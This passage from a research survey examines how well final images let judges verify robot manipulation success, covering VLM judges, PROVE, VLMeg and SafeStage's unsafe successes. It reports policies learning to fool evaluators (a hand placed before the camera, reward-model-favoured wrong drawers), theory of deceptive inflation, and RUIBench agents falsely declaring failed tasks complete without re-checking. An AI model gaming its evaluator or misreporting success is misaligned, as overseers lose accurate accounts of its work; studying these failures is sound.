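| Staged grasping and positioning errors | 0.933 | 0.950 | +1.7 |
| Simulated Meta-World and LIBERO tasks | 0.857 | 0.837 | −2.0 |
| Altered household recordings, start and end frames only | 0.780 | 0.740 | −4.0 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.918 | 0.873 | −4.5 |

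The gains were largest where the camera showed a wide workspace and the decisive object was small. The losses may mean little. The bin-picking set has only 13 successes, so one more mistake among them lowers the score by 3.8 points. In the altered household recordings, half of the failures involve the wrong object. A tight crop could remove the object the robot should have handled, but Navasardyan and colleagues don't test whether this explains the loss.

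A further comparison suggests why cropping works. With Gemma as the judge and Gemini choosing the rectangles, balanced accuracy was 0.768 on full frames, 0.787 on cropped frames, 0.784 when everything outside the rectangle was blacked out instead, and 0.774 when the crop was enlarged to the original frame size. The benefit thus seems to come mostly from removing distractions. Enlargement adds no detail that the camera didn't record, which fits the small gain on assembly.

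### One good image against a whole episode of joint readings

Some of a robot's other sensors run throughout the episode. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (June 2026), Bedi tested whether joint motion could reveal false successes, here meaning failed episodes that the robot's built-in check had recorded as successes. A simulated two-armed robot performed two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction so that a scripted controller sometimes failed for physical reasons.

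For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that a crude check based on joint readings had flagged as successes. The simulator state showed that 159 of the 500 insertions and 238 of the 500 transfers had failed. Bedi tested two detectors, which never received the simulator state, on 150 episodes they hadn't trained on. One used 39 statistics about joint velocities over the whole episode. The other used three numbers from the final image: the horizontal and vertical position of the object's patch of colour, and its area in pixels.

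| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | Joint velocities, whole episode | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Three features of the final image | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Cube transfer | Joint velocities, whole episode | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Three features of the final image | 98.6% | 98.7% |

For peg insertion, a suitable sensor's reading at the end of the task was more useful for judging success than a full record of joint motion. An arm that misses the socket can move almost exactly like one that finds it, whereas failed transfers changed the load on the arm and therefore how its joints moved.

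Even the 65% is probably too high. The simulation had no sensor noise, and in the cube task some of the average differences between true and false successes were around one part in a thousand, which a real robot's noise would hide. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so its movements carried information about the peg that another policy's might not. The study covers only two tasks with a single random seed.

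Bedi's image detector succeeded on insertion, whereas VLMs in FailBench were barely better than guessing on assembly. One difference is that the detector was trained on a single scene, so it could learn where the coloured patch should end up, while a VLM facing an unfamiliar task board has no such reference. The misses may also have been larger in Bedi's images, since Bedi describes the failed pegs as not seated near the socket. Still, the comparison is a reason not to conclude from FailBench that the images lack the answer, because some may contain it in a form that a general model fails to read.

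### Why training makes look-alikes more common

The cases so far involve a fixed policy that produces misleading final images by accident. When the judge's verdicts are used as rewards, as in the nut-assembly task, training can make such images more common.

The best-known case involved human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short video clips and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains on its predictions. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators were fooled even though they saw video and not just a final image. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

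No intention to deceive is necessary for this to happen. A common form of training rewards high scores and penalises the policy for straying from its initial behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use the known solution to this problem, in which

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of e^(r/β)

where r is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all episodes.

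A hypothetical policy grasps the object in 10% of episodes, leaves its hand in front of the object in another 10%, and plainly fails in the remaining 80%. The judge can't distinguish the grasps from the look-alikes and scores both 0.9, while plain failures score 0.1. With β at 0.5, training raises real grasps and look-alikes to about 28% of episodes each. Success as measured by the judge rises from 20% to 55%. Real success also improves, which makes the problem easy to miss. If the look-alikes scored even slightly higher than the real grasps, strong enough training would favour the look-alikes.

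Luo and colleagues observed this pattern with real judges. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, rewarding it with scores from Robometer, a reward model for robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6. On a physical Franka arm, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with the simulator's record in 10.0%.

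Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures almost as high as successes, even though the wrong drawer is in plain view. Before training, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all episodes, so training reinforced both. Failures that the image hides would be reinforced in the same way if they scored as high. Robometer's AUROC over all successes and failures was high, at 0.850, because most failures were obvious, but it was only 0.539 between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

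This suggests running the initial policy once before training, having people or the simulator label the suspicious failures, and comparing their average score with that of the episodes they could replace. This test correctly predicted whether these failures would multiply in all nine of the team's studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. Luo and colleagues also found a fix that works in simulation. They put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, rendered the frames again and rescored them, which removed the credit for the wrong drawer. This wouldn't help with a hand in front of the camera, since the hand would still be there in the new frames.

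Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of learning from evaluators who see only part of what happened. An evaluator who receives observations o forms a belief about the states behind them and judges by the return, or total reward, expected under that belief. If training takes these judgments at face value, it learns

G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over the episodes s′ that the evaluator thinks could lie behind O(s)

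Here G is the true return of an episode, and O(s) is what the evaluator sees of episode s. The policy whose episodes look best to the evaluator therefore ranks highest.

Suppose one policy attempts the grasp and succeeds 60% of the time, and the camera clearly shows the result. A second policy only holds the hand in front of the object. It never succeeds, but it always produces an ambiguous picture, to which the evaluator assigns a 90% probability of showing a real grasp. The first policy earns an average reward of 0.6 and the second earns 0.9, although its true value is zero. Training will favour the second policy unless that probability is below 60%. A judge that treats ambiguous images as successes, as Gemma often did, is therefore especially risky as a source of reward.

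Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not actually optimal must differ from an optimal policy in at least one of two ways. It leads the evaluator to overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), or it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated (overjustification). A robot that spent half its time holding finished work up to the camera would be an example of overjustification.

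An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved would avoid both errors, because they would know how often an ambiguous final image shows a genuine success. Real evaluators don't know this, and the frequency keeps changing during training. Explicitly modelling the evaluator's beliefs helped in three of four small software experiments. It can't always work, because two outcomes that look identical get identical feedback, which reflects only an average of their values.

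### "Cannot tell" as a third verdict

A judge can abstain when the image is ambiguous, as the *ADF-EA* system does when evidence is missing. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scenes, prompts models to abstain if the critical evidence is hidden, too small, blurred or outside the frame.

When the judge should abstain depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking a person to check. Suppose a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as asking. The judge should then answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. If 70% of the episodes that end in a certain image succeeded, answering "yes" would be wrong 30% of the time, so the judge should ask. If 97% succeeded, it should answer "yes". The judge needs a good estimate of that percentage, and retraining the policy can make the estimate wrong.

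Few judges of robot episodes can report that the evidence is insufficient, and none of the 27 that Liang and colleagues tested could. When given views that showed nothing of the task, most of the models that compared two images still reported progress.

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, uncertain, to an agent that can act on the result. The benchmark has 870 simulated household tasks. A VLM chooses the next skill, such as picking up a mug or closing a cabinet, and a program carries it out. The program returns images and a message that the call has finished, but doesn't report whether the skill worked. In the team's own agent, a verifier compares the images from before and after each action with the action's intended effect, and returns success, failure or uncertain. A requirement counts as complete only after a verified success. An uncertain result leaves it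 open, so the agent can move and look again, which a judge of finished recordings can't do.

When Wei and colleagues told ten VLMs after every action whether it had worked, success rates rose by 6.8 to 12.4 percentage points. Giving them the true states of all visible objects added only 2.1 to 3.6 points, though the two kinds of help differ in how directly they bear on the task.

The complete agent, which also has a memory and limits on repeated attempts, raised the success rate of one VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, from 18.5% to 37.3%. The verifier accounted for 3.1 points of that gain, but this figure doesn't isolate the value of the "uncertain" verdict. The verifier and memory made the agent less likely to stop too early, but without limits on searching and retrying, it used up all its allowed steps in 56.1% of episodes, compared with 35.9% with the limits.

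## Comparing the end state with the start and with a stated goal

Even with a sharp final image, a judge needs a clear standard for success. Without one, it may pass a mug that lies on its side in the cabinet, or fail the robot because the cabinet door is open when it was open from the start. An image of the scene before the robot moved can help supply that standard, as can a goal stated in words or shown in another image.

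When the start state and a stated goal are both available, there is a strong case for judging from the end state. People who ask a robot to put a mug in the cabinet mostly care that it ends up there, and a judge that expected a particular route would mark a policy down for finding a better one. The end state is also quick to record and check. If judges have done badly with it so far, the cause may be vague standards more than poor images.

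### How PROVE sets the standard before looking

Lyu and colleagues designed PROVE, which appeared in November 2026, to decide what success looks like in a particular scene before it receives any picture of the outcome. One VLM with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes the conditions and gives the verdict, with no extra training:

1. From the instruction alone, the VLM writes one to four conditions that should hold at the end and that a camera could show.
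2. It receives pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and corrects the conditions. It can name the right mug among several, or drop a demand that the instruction doesn't make.
3. An image generator edits the starting picture to show a plausible successful outcome. The VLM uses this goal image to sharpen the conditions, for example by adding that the object must be fully inside the cabinet, supported and released.
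4. The conditions no longer change. The VLM receives them with the instruction and the images from the end of the episode, but without the goal image. It answers "success" only if the images positively confirm every condition, and otherwise names the main visible defect.

For "turn on the toaster oven by setting the timer", the first step produced four conditions: the timer is not at zero, the indicator light is on, the control is in the "on" position and the door is closed. The VLM removed the door condition after receiving the starting scene, and the light condition after receiving the goal image.

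The test used 6,500 simulated episodes, 100 for each of the 65 single-skill kitchen tasks from Nasiriany and colleagues. People had labelled 3,762 as successes and 2,738 as failures.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator rules | 69.09% | 22.32% | 37.16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 86.12% | 14.50% | 13.42% |
| Conditions from the instruction | 82.52% | 17.02% | 17.81% |
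| Refined with the starting scene and object | 87.89% | 18.01% | 7.81% |
| Refined again with the goal image (PROVE) | 96.83% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
| PROVE, with the goal image also shown at verification | 90.42% | 13.26% | 6.91% |
| PROVE-Lite | 91.20% | 6.21% | 10.69% |

The simulator rules use exact object positions, but their verdicts matched human judgments least often. Their weakness is their standard for success. For example, the rule for closing a blender passes an episode if the lid touches the blender and the gripper has moved away, even if the lid leaves part of the opening uncovered. PROVE had only small camera images, and its verdicts matched human judgments far more often. This is good evidence that the rules' standard was a bigger problem than missing information about the end state.

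Each image reduced a different kind of error. The starting scene more than halved the share of successes that the judge rejected, because the judge stopped demanding things like closing a door that was already open at the start. It didn't reduce the failures that the judge accepted, since an image of the start doesn't show how the objects should finish. The goal image showed that arrangement and cut accepted failures from 18.01% to 5.84%.

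A stronger model made little difference once the conditions were good. PROVE reached 96.88% with GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, in place of the 8B model. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 86.12% when judging directly, but it had only the instruction and the final images, so part of the gap may come from PROVE's extra pictures rather than the order of its steps. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the starting scene from that of the target object's picture, which the team cropped with the simulator's help. A physical robot would need a detector or a photo instead.

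Better standards changed how policies scored and ranked. When Lyu and colleagues rescored four policies with PROVE, RLDX-1's success rate fell from 70.0% under the simulator rules to 40.1%, and it dropped from second place to last. Awomo-0.5I stayed first, but its lead over second place shrank from 16.8 points to 2.4. Reviewers then watched videos of all 8,677 episodes on which the two methods disagreed, without knowing either method's verdict, and agreed with PROVE in 95.42% of them.

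### Why the goal image makes poor evidence

When Lyu and colleagues let the judge compare the final images directly with a generated goal image, agreement fell from 96.83% to 90.42%. They suggest this is likely because the generated image shows only one of many acceptable outcomes, so the judge may penalise valid alternatives, and because it may draw attention away from the real images.

The error counts fit both explanations. When the judge was shown the goal image at verification, it rejected 214 more successes, as one would expect if it treated the image as a template. It also accepted 203 more failures, which a stricter standard would not explain. Perhaps the judge sometimes credited the robot with something that appeared only in the generated image.

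Generated goal images can also be wrong. In one of PROVE's, a fridge door gained a second handle, and in another a copy of one food item replaced a different item. PROVE limits the effect of such errors by taking only text conditions from the image, and a condition about whether the door is open is unlikely to mention a second handle. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which trains robot models, had a VLM review 7,032 new goal images. On first review, 90.7% passed, 7.7% failed and 1.6% were uncertain. Under its review instructions, a pass does not establish the hidden physical state or the execution history.

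### Lowering the heat

A robot told to lower the heat turned it up instead, but the knob still ended in the low range. The simulator rule counted this as a success, while PROVE and the human annotator both marked it as a failure.

Lowering the heat is a change condition, but PROVE's last step doesn't include the starting picture. The knob's starting position can reach it only through the written conditions. In principle this is enough. For a known start x_0, we can write

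f(x_0, x_T) = f_{x_0}(x_T)

The right-hand side is an end-state condition written for this episode, such as "the knob points further left than the two o'clock mark". The comparison works if the VLM reads the starting angle correctly and records it precisely. A looser condition, such as "the heat is low", would leave out the starting angle, which the comparison needs.

PROVE-Lite can't make this comparison. Lyu and colleagues trained this smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, on PROVE's verdicts for 32,500 other episodes. It takes 0.27 seconds per episode instead of 10.21, partly because it doesn't use the starting scene, the object picture or the goal image. Its conditions are the same for every episode of a task. Suppose a knob has settings from 1 to 9 and ends at 3. The robot succeeded if the knob started at 6 and failed if it started at 1, but PROVE-Lite receives the same final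 picture in both cases.

One of PROVE-Lite's possible answers for this task is that the knob made no correct progress or moved the wrong way. When the starting setting varies, the final images don't contain the evidence for that answer. The problem has little effect on PROVE-Lite's overall agreement of 91.20%, because lowering the heat accounts for only 100 of the 6,500 episodes. Getting all of them wrong would lower agreement by about 1.5 percentage points.

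### Training on verdicts about the end state

Lyu and colleagues built PROVE-Lite to supply rewards during training. It gives a verdict S, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and sorts each condition into a class such as "closed", "gap" or "open". Each class has a penalty d between 0 and 1, and each condition has a weight w. The reward R is

C = 1 − sum of (w × d)

R = 0.8 × S + 0.2 × C

If an object rests stably but straddles the rim of a cabinet, the condition "inside" has a penalty of 0.6 and a weight of 0.7, while "stable" has no penalty. C is then 0.58, and the failed episode receives a reward of 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116. The reward for a failure cannot exceed 0.2, so the policy gains more from finishing the task than from coming close.

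On 15 tasks, the policy succeeded in 50.2% of test episodes before training. Its success rate rose to 52.0% after training with the simulator rules as the reward, 54.6% with PROVE-Lite's yes-or-no verdict, and 56.6% with the graded reward. PROVE judged these test episodes and was also used to train PROVE-Lite, so the two may make the same mistakes. The simulator rules rank the four policies in the same order, which is reassuring. But each run had only five rounds of updates, with 40 training episodes per task, which may be too few for a policy to find states that only look right.

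Researchers can also select training data by comparing images from before and after an attempt. Wang, Osterberg and colleagues (2026), in *InSight*, had a robot try new skills and used a VLM to make this comparison. The robot needed 23 attempts to collect 20 accepted examples of twisting open a bottle and 31 to collect 20 of pouring. After training on these examples, the policy succeeded in 92% of twisting trials and 96% of pouring trials, according to human judges.

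This is a success for judging by outcomes. But the policy learns the motion between the two pictures, which was not in the VLM's input. An awkward twist that opened the bottle would enter the training data along with the smooth ones.

### What 96.83% agreement covers

PROVE's 18 images all come from the last second of the episode. The human annotator also relied on the starting scene and closing frames, although a full replay was available for ambiguous cases. PROVE's prompts forbid conditions about "invisible history", so the benchmark didn't test any. If the robot broke a glass early on and then placed the mug correctly, the annotator and PROVE could both record a success, which would count as agreement.

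The reviewers who settled disagreements between PROVE and the simulator rules watched whole videos, but they judged only whether the task succeeded. They did not review episodes on which the two methods agreed, so they never saw any that both wrongly accepted.

Even for end-state conditions, PROVE did much worse on some tasks than its average suggests. Of its 206 errors, 157 came from five tasks: turning on a kettle or a microwave, and fully closing a fridge, a dishwasher or a blender lid. With 100 episodes per task, PROVE was wrong in 31% of the episodes of these five tasks and in less than 1% of the other 6,000. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difficult cases to brief signals, hidden contact and gaps of a few millimetres. The assembly tasks exposed the same limits, and a better statement of the goal doesn't remove them.

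All 6,500 episodes also came from one policy in one simulator. PROVE already agrees with the main annotator slightly more often than a second person did, so a judge that scored higher might only be matching the main annotator's habits more closely.

### Reference pictures and the frame most like success

Other judges do receive a picture of the finished task. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a VLM one picture of the task at its start and one at its completion, and asks whether a robot has moved closer to the goal between two moments. VLMeg, the October 2026 system that Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, uses a similar comparison to reward policies that learn a task from scratch.

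In a test on a faucet task, a VLM judged 20 images, half of them successes. It was right 42% of the time when given only a description of the task, slightly worse than guessing, and every time when given a picture of the start and one of the finished state. The effect is large, but with only 20 images, a judge that is right 86% of the time would get them all right about once in 20 tries. It's also unclear which task was tested, since the paper's main text describes closing the faucet and the appendix describes opening it.

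In all 20 images, the robot's arm was also in almost the same pose as in the expert's successful example. Liu and colleagues tested another 20 images with the arm elsewhere and nothing blocking the view. The VLM mostly answered "no" whatever the faucet looked like, accepting 20% of the successes and rejecting 80% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. As with PROVE's goal image, the example was meant to show the goal, but the VLM seems to have also used it to check details that don't matter. The prompt may have contributed, because the published version for the faucet tasks lacks the instruction to ignore the arm that most of the others include.

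VLMeg avoids the problem by choosing which frame to judge:

1. A video generator, adapted with three to five expert videos, takes the first frame of the episode and produces a video of the task succeeding from there.
2. A small image model compares every frame of the real episode with the late frames of the generated video. This gives each real frame a similarity score s_t.
3. If no score reaches 0.95, the episode gets no success reward and the system doesn't call the VLM.
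4. Otherwise the system picks the frame with the highest score, t* = argmax s_t. The VLM compares it with the first frame and the last generated frame, and answers 1 or 0.

Policies trained this way beat those trained with five other reward models on all 12 tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. When the team judged the last frame of every episode instead, both the verdicts and the policies got worse. That version also skipped step 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the frame. Still, choosing the frame is attractive because an earlier one may show the result clearly if the arm blocks the camera at the end.

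### Success that doesn't last

The frame that looks most like success may show a state that no longer holds when the episode ends. One of VLMeg's tasks on a physical robot is to stack one cube on another. Suppose the robot places the cube on the other after 8 seconds, but the gripper catches it while pulling away, and the episode ends at 12 seconds with the cube on the table. VLMeg would probably pick a frame from around the eighth second. The VLM could judge that frame correctly and answer 1, and every step of the episode would then receive the reward, including the ones that knocked the cube down.

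| What happens to the cube | Stacked at the end? | Judge of the last frame | Judge of the frame most like success |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place, in plain view | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| It stays in place, but the arm hides it at the end | Yes | May reject | Accepts |
| It is in place for a moment, then falls | No | Rejects | Accepts |
| It never gets there | No | Rejects | Rejects |

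(The table assumes that the VLM reads each frame correctly.) If φ(x) is 1 when the cube is stacked in state x and 0 otherwise, the last frame is evidence about φ(x_T), which is whether the cube is stacked at the end. VLMeg instead chooses a frame as evidence about the maximum of φ(x_t) over the episode, which is whether the cube was stacked at any point. That is a history condition, so changing the frame also changes the question from how the episode ended to what happened during it.

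Meta-World can't expose this weakness because it counts the third row as a success. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, says an episode succeeds if the goal holds at any point. This convention is common. The documentation for ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark, distinguishes success at any point from success at the end, and notes that research on learning from demonstrations typically reports the first. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a brief lift as a success, and *OpenRUA* (2026) keeps a recorded success even if the state later changes.

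Counting a task as a success if the goal is met at any moment can reward luck. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), one task is to push a cube to within 2 cm of a target. The cube is much more likely to slide through the target by accident than to stop there, so the benchmark defines success by the cube's position at the end of the episode and reports momentary success separately.

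The right rule depends on the task. A doorbell needs to ring only once, but a stacked cube should stay stacked, and Liu and colleagues describe the stacking task as requiring a stable final placement. VLMeg could keep most of its advantage by also sending the VLM the last frame and asking whether the result in the clearer frame still holds. If the arm hides the cube in the last frame, the robot can move its arm away and take another picture.

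### Agents that don't look

A good image of the end state is useful only if the robot's controller checks it. In *RUIBench*, the agents decide when a task is complete. Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%.

The benchmark's judge, a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra, worked from images that the agents had already received. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex also runs on GPT-6 Astra, so a lack of ability can't explain why it claimed success where the judge recognised failure. In one episode, Codex had to build a chain of dominoes that would topple towards a bell. It wrote that one domino had fallen during handling but still declared the task complete. The judge pointed out that the chain was broken.

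Agents often made false claims without looking at the scene again. This was true of 69.7% of Claude Code's false claims and 92.1% of Codex's. It is less clear why a fresh copy does better. The reason may be that it has no plan or earlier expectations to bias its judgment, and PROVE addresses a similar concern by fixing the conditions before showing the outcome. Whatever the reason, requiring a separate check of the final images before an agent may declare success would be an easy precaution.

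Checking individual actions helped less. Automatic checks after each grasp and placement agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. With these checks, the share of failed episodes that ended in a false claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% when the robot also retried failed actions. The success rate didn't improve in either case. A robot can place every domino successfully and still leave a gap too wide for the chain to work.

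Even some of the 23 tasks that the researchers kept for the fresh judge have rules that can't be checked from a final image. In a treasure hunt, for example, the robot is allowed to lift only one of four shells to find a coin. If it lifts a second shell and puts it back, the final image may look the same as if it had followed the rule.

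## Safe and unsafe routes to the same end state

In a kitchen, a robot can break objects on the way to the right end state. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unsafe success in which a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle is resting on the can. If the robot moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle falls, but the can still reaches the plate and an ordinary goal check records a success.

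To count such cases, evaluators record two facts about each episode. S is 1 if the robot reached the goal, and V is 1 if it broke a safety requirement. An unsafe success has S = 1 and V = 1, so

success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

unsafe share of successes = unsafe success rate / success rate

These rates are easy to confuse. If 30 of 100 episodes succeed and 6 of those 30 break a rule, the unsafe success rate is 6%, but 20% of the successes are unsafe. The violation rate also counts the 70 failed episodes, so it could be anywhere from 6% to 76%.

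### Why one end state has many routes

Most goals specify little more than where one object should end up. "The can is on the plate" determines roughly where the can must be and perhaps requires the gripper to have let go. It leaves open the order in which the robot moves things, the path the can takes, how fast it travels, how hard the gripper squeezes and what else the arm touches. In SafeStage, a policy sends the arm eight numbers 15 times a second, so a 50-second episode contains 6,000 numbers. The goal check uses only a few numbers from the end of the episode, so very many different sequences can satisfy it.

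A safety requirement rules out some of these routes but usually doesn't change the goal. To move the can safely, the robot must first put the bottle somewhere else. The can ends up on the plate either way, but after the unsafe route the bottle lies where it fell. In another SafeStage task, the robot must carry a dumbbell past a fragile pair of glasses with enough clearance. If it carries the dumbbell straight over the glasses and doesn't drop it, the end state can be exactly the same as after a safe detour.

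### What a violation leaves behind

The fallen bottle stays down, so a final image can show it if the bottle is in view. But the judge also needs to know that the bottle was standing at the start, and must be asked about it. A judge asked only whether the can is on the plate may correctly answer "yes" with the fallen bottle in full view. Smaller changes are harder to see. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a violation if the robot pushes a bystander object more than 5 mm. At about 2 mm per pixel, a 5 mm shift is two or three pixels, and only a comparison with the starting image would reveal it.

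Other violations change the end state in ways that an ordinary camera doesn't show. A door hinge may crack inside, or the gripper may contaminate food by touching it. One group of tasks in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forbids this contamination. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) shows a wine bottle that falls behind the furniture, out of the camera's view. Another camera would show the bottle, and an inspection might reveal the crack.

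Some violations, such as moving the dumbbell over the glasses, leave no trace in the end state. Similarly, a robot may be required to close a jar before lifting it. If it lifts the jar open, spills nothing and closes it afterwards, the violation doesn't show. Because a safe route would produce the same end state in both cases, a better camera can't lower the error bound for a judge that has only the final image.

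The kind of trace a violation leaves depends partly on luck. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that slip from the gripper on the way and still land in the target area, though the same slip could have left a broken cup on the floor.

### Before, during and after the move

SafeStage has 97 simulated tasks, each built around one hazard. Luo and colleagues made sure that every task has at least one safe solution and a direct, unsafe one. They sort the tasks by when the hazard should change what the robot does.

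**Initial-state hazards (27 tasks).** Something in the starting scene has to be made safe before the robot moves its target, such as the bottle on the can. An episode is a violation if

h(x_0) = 1 and t_commit < t_resolve

Here h(x_0) is 1 if the hazard is present at the start. The time t_commit is when moving the target can first upset the arrangement, for example when the can lifts off, and t_resolve is when the arrangement becomes safe. Touching or grasping the can isn't a violation unless it unsettles the bottle.

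**Execution-time hazards (40 tasks).** The danger lies in the movement itself, as with the dumbbell and the glasses. An episode is a violation if

φ(x_t, a_t) = 0 for at least one step t during the part being checked

where φ is 1 as long as the state and action at that step are safe. For the dumbbell, the check uses a three-dimensional zone around and above the glasses. Entering it for a moment is enough, even if the dumbbell touches nothing.

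**Final-state hazards (30 tasks).** The robot reaches the goal but leaves something unstable or otherwise unsafe. In one task it has to put an orange on a plate. If it lets go from too high, the orange may meet the goal for an instant, then bounce or roll away. An episode is a violation if

ψ(x*) = 0

where x* is the state after the scene has had time to settle. Once the goal holds, the simulator keeps the robot still and runs for five more seconds. The function ψ then checks conditions such as whether the object has enough support, stands clear of the edge and has stopped moving.

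The initial-state and execution-time checks are history conditions. The final-state check is close to an end-state condition, but it uses a state later than the one in which the goal was first met.

Each task has only one safety check. If removing the can makes the bottle fall and hit something else, this counts as one violation. But if the robot handles the bottle correctly and then hits an unrelated object, the episode can still count as safe.

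To test the automatic checks, Luo and colleagues gave people the safety requirement and had them watch 240 videos. People agreed with 95.81% of the violations the program flagged, and the program flagged 98.77% of the episodes people considered unsafe. So people can see most of these violations when they watch the whole episode and know what to look for.

### Seven in ten successes were unsafe

Luo and colleagues tested four policies without training them on the benchmark: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy. Each policy attempted every task under three versions of the instruction, in three fixed scenes, ten times per scene. That makes 11,640 episodes per version and 34,920 in all.

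With the plain instruction, 33.74% of episodes reached the goal, but only 9.84% did so safely. The other 23.90% reached it unsafely, making up 70.84% of all successes (23.90 / 33.74).

| Hazard | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes | Violations, all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 30.52% | 3.83% | 87.5% | 91.76% |
| Execution | 34.79% | 17.10% | 50.8% | 67.92% |
| Final state | 35.22% | 5.56% | 84.2% | 52.11% |
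| All tasks | 33.74% | 9.84% | 70.84% | 69.66% |

The policies almost never dealt with a hazard before moving the target. This is plausible for controllers that learned to act on the object named in the instruction, because the safe solution requires handling an object the instruction doesn't mention.

Safety instructions didn't fix this. A general reminder to work safely raised safe successes from 9.84% to 10.11% of episodes. The policies also received specific warnings, such as that the bottle was resting on the can and had to be moved first. These lowered safe successes to 5.91%. The overall success rate also fell, to 22.02%, and 73.16% of the remaining successes were unsafe. Final-state violations fell from 52.11% to 45.72% of episodes, but execution-time violations rose from 67.92% to 77.94%. The experiment doesn't show why, but the policies may follow longer commands poorly because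 they learned mostly from short ones.

Every task has a hazard on the most direct route. The 71% figure therefore shows that these policies rarely avoid such hazards when they meet them, but it doesn't estimate how often robots are unsafe in ordinary use. It also shows that a goal check doesn't distinguish safe routes from unsafe ones.

### How often it happens in ordinary tasks

Two groups looked for unsafe successes in tasks not designed around a hazard, and got very different results. Kim and colleagues had GR00T N1.5 attempt six kinds of pick-and-place task in simulated kitchens, 100 times each. Two people watched the videos for drops, collisions and other unsafe events. After the team excluded 80 unclear or unusual episodes, 41 of the remaining 399 successes (10.3%) were unsafe.

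Fan and colleagues instead used numerical limits on the simulator's measurements, including 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for some carried objects and 2 cm of slip in the gripper. In 18 kinds of task from the same family of simulated kitchens, each policy broke at least one limit in 38.0% to 55.8% of its successes. GR00T N1.5 had the highest rate. A person watching a video can easily miss a hard push against a cabinet, and may not think a cup tilted 16 degrees is worth reporting.

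The two studies used different tasks, so they don't measure exactly the same thing. But their rates differ by a factor of five even though the kitchens were similar and the policy model was the same, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. The limits are partly a matter of choice. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from a standard for contact between robots and people, and they say that their limits are not certification thresholds.

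### How many would a final image reveal?

None of these rates measures how many violations are visible in a final image. The automatic checks in SafeStage used exact positions and contacts from the simulator, and the people who verified the results of those checks watched whole videos. No published study seems to have given a judge only the final images of unsafe successes and counted how many the judge identified.

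The closest design is in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which tests VLMs on single frames, pairs of frames and short videos. Its single-frame labels come from the simulator's contact records but cover only what is happening in that frame, so a frame taken after the arm has moved away from an obstacle can count as safe even if the arm hit it earlier.

In SafeStage, about 38% of the unsafe successes with the plain instruction were in final-state tasks, 31% in initial-state tasks and 31% in execution-time tasks. An image taken after the five-second wait could show many of the final-state violations, such as an orange that has rolled off its plate, though an image taken the instant the goal was met would miss the orange. Many initial-state violations would leave a fallen or displaced object, which the image would show if the object stayed in view. Some execution-time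 violations leave visible evidence, such as a toppled stack of cans, while others leave none, such as a dumbbell passing over the glasses. So a well-timed final image might reveal a good share of these violations, but the benchmark doesn't establish how large a share.

Even when the frames include the unsafe event, models often fail to recognise it. Kim and colleagues gave VLMs 16 moments from four cameras, centred in unsafe episodes on the moment things went wrong. Always answering "safe" would be right on 66.7% of the 249 episodes. GPT-5-mini, the best model without extra training, was right on 72.7%, and the best model trained on the team's data reached 74.7%. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among those tested and may do better.

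### A robot that does nothing breaks nothing

In SafeStage, GR00T had the lowest final-state violation rate, at 39.33%. It also had the lowest success rate, at 10.62% across all tasks. Of those successes, 79% were unsafe, the largest share of any policy. Its violation rate was probably low largely because it seldom got as far as putting anything down.

ManiGuard separates caution from inaction. Peng and colleagues built 200 simulated household tasks in six families, such as retrieving an object from crowded tableware or closing a jar before carrying it. A monitor checks the safety rules at every step but never stops the episode, so a robot can break a rule and still go on to finish. The team also records whether the robot touched any relevant object at all, which gives

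violation rate = share of episodes with contact × violation rate in those episodes

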